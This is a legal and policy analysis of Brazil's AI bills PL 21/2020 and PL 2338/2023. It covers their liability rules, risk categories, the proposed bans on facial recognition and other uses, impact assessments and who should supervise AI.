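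The coalition feared that companies would blame an algorithm for anticompetitive conduct, and that a general fault-based rule would strengthen this defence. It thought lawmakers had to take the defence seriously because in some cases no human may have given an instruction. It therefore proposed objective criteria for infringements involving AI, restrictions built into the design of the systems, and specialists in algorithmic behaviour for the competition authority's investigations.

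The coalition's fear looks exaggerated for companies, because Brazil's competition law (Law 12.529 of 2011) already defines infringements regardless of fault, and article 4 of the approved text calls for harmony with that law. The coalition's argument is stronger for directors, because the same law holds them responsible only if they acted with intent or negligence.

### Three cases

Paragraphs 3 and 4 of article 6 exclude many disputes from the general rule. In consumer relations, paragraph 3 makes the responsible party liable "regardless of guilt" under the Consumer Protection Code, but only to the extent of its actual participation in the harmful event. Paragraph 4 makes public bodies, and private companies providing public services, liable for damage their agents cause to others. They can recover the money from an agent who acted with intent or fault. Paragraph 4 repeats article 37, paragraph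 6 of the Constitution almost word for word.

A bank customer whose account a fraud-detection system wrongly freezes would fall under paragraph 3, and would have to prove only that the service was defective and caused a loss, not that anyone was at fault. But the words "effective participation" could still have cost the customer money. Suppose the loss is R$10,000, and a court attributes 30% of it to the bank and 70% to the company that built the software. Under article 25 of the Consumer Protection Code, those who cause damage together are jointly liable, so the customer can collect the full R$10,000 from the bank, which can then claim R$7,000 from the software company. If "effective participation" caps what each party owes, the bank pays only R$3,000, and the customer has to pursue the software company for the rest, even though it may be abroad or insolvent.

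Because paragraph 3 also refers to the Code, a court could have kept joint liability. That would have left the limit with little purpose, which is a reason to expect banks to have argued for the other reading. TozziniFreire Advogados considered paragraph 3 consistent with article 12 of the Code and did not comment on the limit. It asked the Senate to add exclusions from liability, including one the Code already contains, for cases where the consumer or a third party is solely to blame.

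Someone whom the police wrongly arrest after a false facial recognition match would have a claim against the state under paragraph 4. The paragraph does not include the words "regardless of guilt", but the constitutional rule it repeats imposes strict liability, as Mulholland said at the hearing. The Heinrich-Böll commentary used such arrests, which had already happened in Rio de Janeiro and other states, to illustrate the "enormous burden" that article 6, VI would place on victims. The example is wrong for claims against the police, because the victim would not have to prove fault and an ordinary law could not have changed the constitutional rule.

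The example is stronger when the claim is against the private company that supplied the software, which probably has no consumer relation with the person arrested and may not provide a public service itself. Rosenvald also warned that some courts, including the Superior Court of Justice, still require fault when the state's wrong is an omission. A state government could argue that failing to check the match was an omission, though the arrest itself is plainly an act.

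Neither exception would cover a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software, because she is not the employer's customer and the employer is not a public body. Suppose the software marks down people from certain neighbourhoods and so screens out many Black applicants. Without the bill, she could argue that automated screening is risky by nature under article 927, the view Rosenvald took of AI that discriminates. With the bill in force, the employer could reply that Congress preferred fault-based liability.

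If the court agreed with the employer, the applicant would have to show what it or its supplier did wrong, such as using the software without testing it for bias. The employer could cite "best market practices" in its defence, and if most employers used untested software, they could all use that defence. Because the software processed her personal data, a judge could reverse the burden of proof under Article 42 of the LGPD if it would be too heavy for her. Even so, she would be in a harder position than the bank customer, and her case illustrates the critics' argument much better than that of the person arrested by the police.

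### The defence of the clause

Few people defended the clause, and nobody on the liability panel did. The clearest endorsement came from the law firm TozziniFreire, which called the clause the right choice for a bill meant to encourage AI development. The firm added that the liability rules of the LGPD, the internet law and the Consumer Protection Code would still apply in their own fields.

ABO2O (2022), an association of digital-economy companies including online marketplaces and digital banks, gave the fullest defence of fault-based liability in general. It argued that companies will invest in care if they pay only when they are negligent, but will lose interest in preventing harm if they have to pay however careful they are. It also opposed strict liability in the development phase, where it thought such liability would threaten innovation and trade secrets. ABO2O cited Ivar Hartmann,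 a professor at the business school Insper, who said that courts should consider a company's efforts as well as the result. But Hartmann found it almost contradictory to exempt consumer cases from the fault-based rule, since they would probably make up most of the incidents.

The argument about incentives is weak, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes still gains by spending R$100,000 on a safeguard that prevents R$500,000 in expected damages. Strict liability does make the company pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and this extra cost could keep some useful products off the market. Mulholland replied that when the Consumer Protection Code came into force, critics predicted that strict liability would end technological development, and the opposite happened. She offered no measurements, and Brazilian industry might have grown under either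 rule, but the example at least shows that strict liability can coexist with innovation.

Even ABO2O wanted the clause changed, because it found the wording "extremely" broad and thought it ignored the differences between technologies and between phases of development. One of its alternatives was to presume fault in some higher-risk cases, so that the operator would have to prove its diligence. It cited the bill's impact reports in support, but the Chamber had already dropped them.

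ABO2O's other alternative was to delete liability from the bill, which Schreiber and Mulholland also wanted. The two professors thought existing law would then often lead to strict liability, while ABO2O regarded fault as the general rule and wanted more time for debate.

### Neither subjective nor objective

André Fernandes, a founder of IP.rec, disagreed with both the clause and the plan to delete it. In *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* (2022), which he sent to the Commission after the hearing, he argued that the panel was right to reject fault-based liability but misunderstood the alternative. In his view, truly strict ("objective") liability allows no defence unless the law expressly provides one. He gave Brazil's law on nuclear damage as an example.

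Fernandes proposed a middle category, "transubjective" liability, a term he took from the Brazilian jurist Pontes de Miranda. It covers people who answer for harm indirectly, because they chose or supervised someone badly or because they run a risky business. The law would expressly make AI developers liable unless they proved one of the defences it allows, so victims would not have to uncover the developer's negligence. Fernandes thought Congress should write this into the AI law because Brazilian courts apply the law creatively and need a clear instruction.

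Part of this disagreement is about labels. Most Brazilian lawyers call the Consumer Protection Code's regime strict even though it allows defences, and Mulholland told the hearing that strict liability leaves room to contest causation. Fernandes did not list the defences he would allow, so it is unclear how his rule would differ from the Code in practice. His argument for an express rule is more substantial, because courts have seldom used article 927's risk rule. The coalition's submission, for which he was a contact, repeats some of his vocabulary but does not propose his third category.

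### Liability in PL 2338/2023

The Commission ignored the panel's advice to leave liability out. Its draft of December 2022, which the Senado Federal published with the final report, requires suppliers and operators of AI systems to compensate fully for the damage they cause, whatever the system's degree of autonomy. Liability is strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems. For all others, the draft presumes fault and reverses the burden of proof in the victim's favour. The job applicant would therefore not have to prove negligence in either case, though where fault is presumed, the employer could try to prove that it had taken proper care.

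This second tier resembles what ABO2O suggested for riskier systems, and the draft went well beyond the industry's compromise. But the draft also limited strict liability to the extent of each party's participation in the damage. The bank customer could have faced the same dispute over that limit as under PL 21/2020, although the duty to compensate in full would have given the customer a stronger argument.

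The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 dropped the two tiers. It leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Protection Code and other cases to the Civil Code and special laws. The system's autonomy and level of risk are among the factors that determine the regime. Judges must reverse the burden of proof where the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or where the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. This is close to what Schreiber and Mulholland had recommended, but gives victims more help with evidence. The job applicant's claim would be less certain than under the Commission's draft, because a court would again have to decide whether the risk rule in article 927 applies.

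The Chamber has been slow to produce its own version. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still working on his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026), and he made progress conditional on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

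## Risk categories, bans on facial recognition and a supervisory authority

Besides compensation for harm, the critics wanted the law to prevent some of it by classifying AI systems by risk, banning the most dangerous uses and having an authority supervise the rest. The approved text of PL 21/2020 contains a general rule on risk, but it bans no use of AI and creates no supervisory authority.

### Risk in the approved text

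Article 6, III requires public authorities to match their intervention to each system's specific risks and their probability, weighed against the system's benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI. This test is sensible for hospital software that decides which patients a doctor sees first. The regulator would ask how much time the software saves and whether it makes more mistakes than the nurses who would otherwise sort the patients.

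The test works less well for cameras that compare every passenger in a metro station with a police list. There is no similar system without AI, because no police force could check so many faces by hand. The regulator would have to weigh arrests against the privacy of innocent people, and article 6 has no rule for when a right should outweigh a benefit.

Paragraph 1 directs authorities to encourage innovation through flexible regulation where the risk is low. Where they find a high risk in a specific case, paragraph 2 lets them request information on the system's safety measures, within the limits of trade secrecy. The text defines neither level, and paragraph 2 is nearly circular because an authority can request the information only after finding a high risk, but may need that information to find it. Article 8 reduces the problem slightly by requiring sectoral bodies to monitor how companies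 manage risk. A determined regulator could also have required regular reports under its power to establish duties.

The missing definitions also drew criticism from abroad. *Brazil’s Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an analysis by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) in Washington, warned that case-by-case discretion could make supervision inconsistent and arbitrary. It listed factors that a law could name, including the degree of human control, the number of people affected, the severity of the possible harm, the potential for misuse and how easy the damage would be to detect and repair. ICNL accepted self-regulation for lower-risk systems, so it disagreed with the bill's supporters only about higher-risk ones.

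In *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei*, the joint submission from the AI ethics society and PUCRS, Sarlet, Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022) argued that without defined risk levels, the courts would decide which systems were risky. But their redraft of the clause also defines no levels and keeps the Chamber's wording almost unchanged.

An innovation unit in the Ministry of Economy objected to the word "concrete", which the Portuguese text attaches to the risks of AI. Its comments appear in Consultoria Legislativa do Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a draft summary of 102 submissions to the Commission of Jurists. The unit argued that a risk is only a probability and might never count as concrete, and that the bill set no such condition for the risks of systems without AI. A court could have read the word more generously, as meaning the risks of the particular case,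 and the Senate's English version has "specific risks". The unit also mentioned the words "tangible" and "real", which article 6, III does not contain, so its comments may partly concern an earlier draft.

### The European yardstick and Steibel's two points

Many critics measured the bill against the AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It banned a few uses as unacceptable, such as manipulating people through subliminal techniques. It allowed high-risk uses, such as those in policing, border control, the courts and critical infrastructure, only if the system met requirements such as technical documentation and human oversight. It required disclosure that chatbots and some other systems were AI, and imposed no new duties on the rest.

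Canziani told the Chamber that her text took its risk-based management from the European Union. The text adopted the principle that rules should be proportional to risk, but left out the lists that show companies and regulators which risk category a system belongs to.

Steibel, the director of ITS Rio, made two criticisms of the bill in *Dois axiomas para regulação de AI no Brasil* (2022), the slides for his hearing before the Commission of Jurists. He argued that the bill defined AI as a general category when it should define particular kinds of application, and that it applied a single set of rules to all of them. Rules that scale with risk would let lawmakers separate what they should ban from what they should encourage.

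ITS Rio's written contribution compared the risks of a chatbot with those of live facial recognition in public spaces. Both can cause harm, but hardly to the same degree or to the same people. The institute thought the European model could best combine protecting rights with innovation, and accepted that some risks might justify a precautionary ban.

Like PL 21/2020, the European proposal began with a general definition of AI, and it addressed particular applications only through its lists of banned and high-risk uses. Brazil could therefore have met most of Steibel's first objection by acting on his second, while keeping its general definition.

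Business groups also mostly liked risk-based rules, but they disagreed about who should classify systems and when. According to the Consultoria Legislativa do Senado Federal, the technology association Brasscom did not want the law to decide in advance which activities were high-risk, and would have let companies classify their own systems. Another business submission proposed three risk levels, with a ban on unacceptable uses and official review of each company's classification. A third wanted to focus on platforms with about 45 million users, which would exclude police cameras in most Brazilian cities, because it held that only dominant platforms could really harm people.

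### The uses the coalition wanted to ban

Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected to omissions in the approved text and asked the Senate in June 2022 to prohibit five uses of AI, arguing that their risks to fundamental rights were too hard to avoid, mitigate or compensate for.

The coalition's first concern was facial recognition in public spaces. It argued that the technology is inaccurate and racially biased, and that police use of biometric data creates a cycle in which systems learn from records already distorted by structural racism, then direct more police attention at the same groups. The argument about accuracy may weaken as the technology improves, but the objection to mass surveillance would remain, because even a perfectly accurate system would have to scan everyone who walks past.

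The coalition made a similar argument against predictive policing, the use of data to identify suspicious situations or people. It called the underlying data opaque, racist and inconsistent, and said that nobody had shown any benefit for public security.

It supported banning autonomous weapons because they put life at risk, leave humans with a minimal part in the decision and make it impossible to hold their operators fully responsible. Sarlet and colleagues pointed out that combat drones often follow preset rules without learning, and article 2 of the bill excludes automation that runs only on preset parameters from its definition of AI. If the Senate had simply added a ban to the approved text, it would not have covered many of these weapons.

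The coalition treated emotion recognition as an example of AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to manipulate them. It added that there is no scientific basis for identifying emotions from facial expressions alone. The second reason weakens the first, since a system that cannot read emotions is a poor tool for exploiting them. The second is the better reason for a ban, at least where an employer or a police officer would act on the result.

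The coalition also opposed social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness based on their social conduct or personality and can unfairly prevent them from exercising their rights. It wanted the relevant regulator to be able to ban other uses later.

The coalition's list went beyond the European proposal, which did not ban predictive policing or emotion recognition outright and did not cover purely military systems. The PUCRS scholars went further and would have prohibited mass monitoring and the profiling of individuals, even for public security, as well as systems that hinder the United Nations' development goals. A ban on all profiling would cover ordinary credit scoring, and few companies could tell in advance whether their product would hinder a development goal. The coalition's list is easier to apply because it names recognisable uses.

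The coalition's list appears twice under the heading of risk in the Senate's summary, but it counts roughly as one demand because the second entry came from another civil-society group that used the same words. A separate civil-society contributor complained that the bills' generic approach ignored both an international consensus on limiting facial recognition and the progress of the debate in Brazil's courts and legislatures. One business contributor argued that even in the riskier cases the law should require safeguards and never block the technology.

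### The arrest figures of 2019

Campaigners against facial recognition in Brazil often say that 90% of the people arrested through it in 2019 were Black. The figure comes from *Retratos da Violência*, a 2019 report by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that monitors policing and violence. In the report, the researcher Pablo Nunes counted 151 people arrested through facial recognition in four states between March and October of that year. Of the 42 whose skin colour was known, 90.5% were Black, a category that in Brazilian statistics combines *preto* (black) and *pardo* (brown).

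The percentage therefore represents 38 people. Data are missing for another 109, so the true share among all 151 could in principle be anywhere between 25% and 97%. The missing cases probably did not differ much from the known ones, but the sample is small and not random.

The 90% figure looks less extreme when compared with the population where the arrests took place. About 56% of Brazilians are Black by this definition, but the share is about 80% in Bahia, where roughly half of the arrests took place. A fair comparison would also need the skin colour of the people on the police lists that the cameras search. If those lists are already disproportionately Black, even an error-free system would lead police to arrest a disproportionate number of Black people.

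For the same reason, the figure cannot show that the software misidentifies Black people more often. It counts arrests, many of which may have been of the right person. To measure errors, researchers would need the number of false matches for each group, including people the police stopped and released. The figure does support the coalition's argument about the cycle, because in the known cases the burden of a new police technology fell almost entirely on the group that Brazilian policing already targeted most. That is a reason to demand records from every police force that uses the cameras, which the approved text did not do.

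### The impact report

The original text let governments ask developers and operators to publish AI impact reports, which offered at least a starting point for such records.

Data Privacy Brasil welcomed the idea of an AI impact report in 2021 but found it too vague to work. It cited the LGPD, which had created a similar report for personal data without setting out even a minimum procedure, leaving companies unsure what to do. The organisation proposed requiring a report before any high-risk system is used. The report would state the system's purpose, techniques and data sources, the method used to assess its risks, and any internal audits. Data Privacy Brasil also wanted the report to cover more than privacy, because AI can affect freedom of religion, association and expression.

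Public participation was the more ambitious part of Data Privacy Brasil's proposal. The organisation wanted affected people to help write the report as well as read it. It cited Canada, where government departments assess algorithmic systems during design and again before use, and publish the results. It also argued that Brazilian public bodies should consult the people affected before signing a contract for an AI system, and that trade secrets should not prevent an audit.

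The approved text has no such report. Article 6, V requires regulators to study the effects of a new rule before they impose it on AI, but the text would not have required companies to study the effects of their systems before using them on the public.

The coalition asked for the report again in 2022, this time as a human rights assessment that would also look at effects on whole groups. It recommended an assessment when design begins, when development ends, after any substantial change, before someone buys or uses the system, and periodically after that. It wanted outside reviewers and marginalised groups to take part, and warned that a report written only by experts would create the technocracy it was supposed to prevent. This would be a heavy burden for a small company with a harmless product, but the coalition's closing recommendation mentions only high-risk systems, which again requires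 the law to define them.

### Who should supervise

The coalition thought it made sense to discuss a supervisory authority only if Congress first wrote specific obligations into the law, because a law without duties leaves nothing to supervise. If Congress did so, supervision would be necessary.

Even then, the coalition questioned whether creating one new authority after another was an effective way to deal with technology. Brazil had already created a data protection authority, the ANPD, and Congress was discussing supervision of social media platforms in another bill. But the coalition also asked whether the law would go unenforced without an independent body that had its own budget. It left the question open, which is a problem for its own proposal on bans because someone would have to extend the list.

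Ivo Correa argued in the legal news outlet Jota in August 2021 that sector regulators should oversee AI because they have the relevant expertise. The central bank knows how banks manage risk, he wrote, and the problems of AI in aviation have little in common with those in health care. He warned against creating a "super powerful" AI authority and against giving the job to the ANPD. Data Privacy Brasil quoted him in support of using the experience of existing regulators, but it also wanted a council with members from government, business, universities and civil society to coordinate them. An academic group that had commented on the original text, apparently the FGV centre, praised the approved text for its sectoral approach.

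The extracts on this subject in the Senate's summary divide fairly clearly by type of contributor. None of the seven business extracts contains a call for a new AI regulator, and in six the contributor opposes one or calls it premature. The advertisers' association ABA thought existing bodies could each act within their powers, while Brasscom suggested an advisory council. Civil society was less united. One group thought an independent regulator was ideal in theory but preferred a steering committee for now, and another would have left enforcement to the courts. A joint submission from civil society and academia raised the possibility of turning the ANPD into a full regulatory agency with a department for AI.

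One academic submission supported a new agency because it could examine a company's trade secrets without exposing them to competitors. Sarlet and colleagues also wanted a dedicated public body, but the summary does not list their request under this heading, so these counts are rough.

The best argument against relying on sector regulators alone came from a business submission on banking, which pointed out that most companies have no sector regulator and warned that banks would have to follow rules their unregulated competitors could ignore. An employer whose software rejects job applicants has no such regulator. Neither does a police force that uses facial recognition, because no independent agency regulates policing in the way the central bank regulates banks, and the LGPD largely excludes data processing for public security. Article 8 would therefore have left police facial recognition,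 the most disputed use of AI, with the weakest supervision.

The Ministry of Economy's innovation unit proposed a compromise in which a national authority would set strategy and policies common to all sectors, while sectoral bodies would monitor companies in their own fields. The unit warned that sectoral rules alone could conflict and damage the business environment. ITS Rio also favoured cooperation among several regulators, and wanted them to run sandboxes jointly because a new product often falls under more than one of them.

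### Risk, bans and the regulator in PL 2338/2023

The successor bill adopted much of this. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 lists prohibited uses in article 13 and high-risk uses in article 14, including recruitment, access to education and essential services, medical diagnosis and the administration of justice. It requires an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems and makes the conclusions public, except for trade secrets. The table shows what happened to the coalition's five proposed bans.

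| Use | European proposal, April 2021 | PL 2338/2023, as passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public spaces | Real-time use by police banned, with exceptions | Real-time use banned, with four groups of exceptions |
| Predictive policing | High-risk when it assesses individuals | Banned when it uses personality or past behaviour to predict a person's offences |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the law if purely military | Banned, but the bill excludes systems used only for national defence |
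| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; high-risk in some police and border uses | High-risk |
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for public authorities where illegitimate or disproportionate |

The exceptions for facial recognition are wide. Police may use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's permission, if other evidence is unavailable and the offence is not minor. They may also use it to look for victims and missing people, deal with a serious and imminent threat to life, catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, recapture fugitives, and carry out arrest warrants.

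The exception for warrants matters most because Brazilian police already use facial recognition mainly to find wanted people, and a camera that searches for them has to scan everyone else as well. The ban would therefore leave much of the existing practice in place. The draft by the Commission of Jurists had been stricter. It required both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation, and had no general exception for warrants. The coalition continued to call for a complete ban after the bill reached the Chamber in 2025.

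The Senate chose a supervisory system close to the ministry's compromise. The ANPD would coordinate a national system of regulators and cover areas that have no regulator, while sectoral bodies would keep their own fields. This fills the gap that article 8 of PL 21/2020 left in the supervision of the job applicant's employer. It also avoids the additional agency that the coalition had doubts about, but gives the ANPD the role Correa had warned against. In September 2025 the federal government turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency, as the joint submission had suggested three years earlier.

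Brazil may pass a law on facial recognition before it passes the AI bill. A separate bill was on the agenda for the Chamber's floor in July 2026, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). The bill, PL 1828/23 by Deputy Rodrigo Gambale, would limit facial recognition and biometric identification and provide for human intervention, according to Gazeta Digital's *Câmara dos deputados pode votar projeto sobre câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). If Congress passes both bills with different exceptions, the courts will have to decide which exceptions the police must follow.
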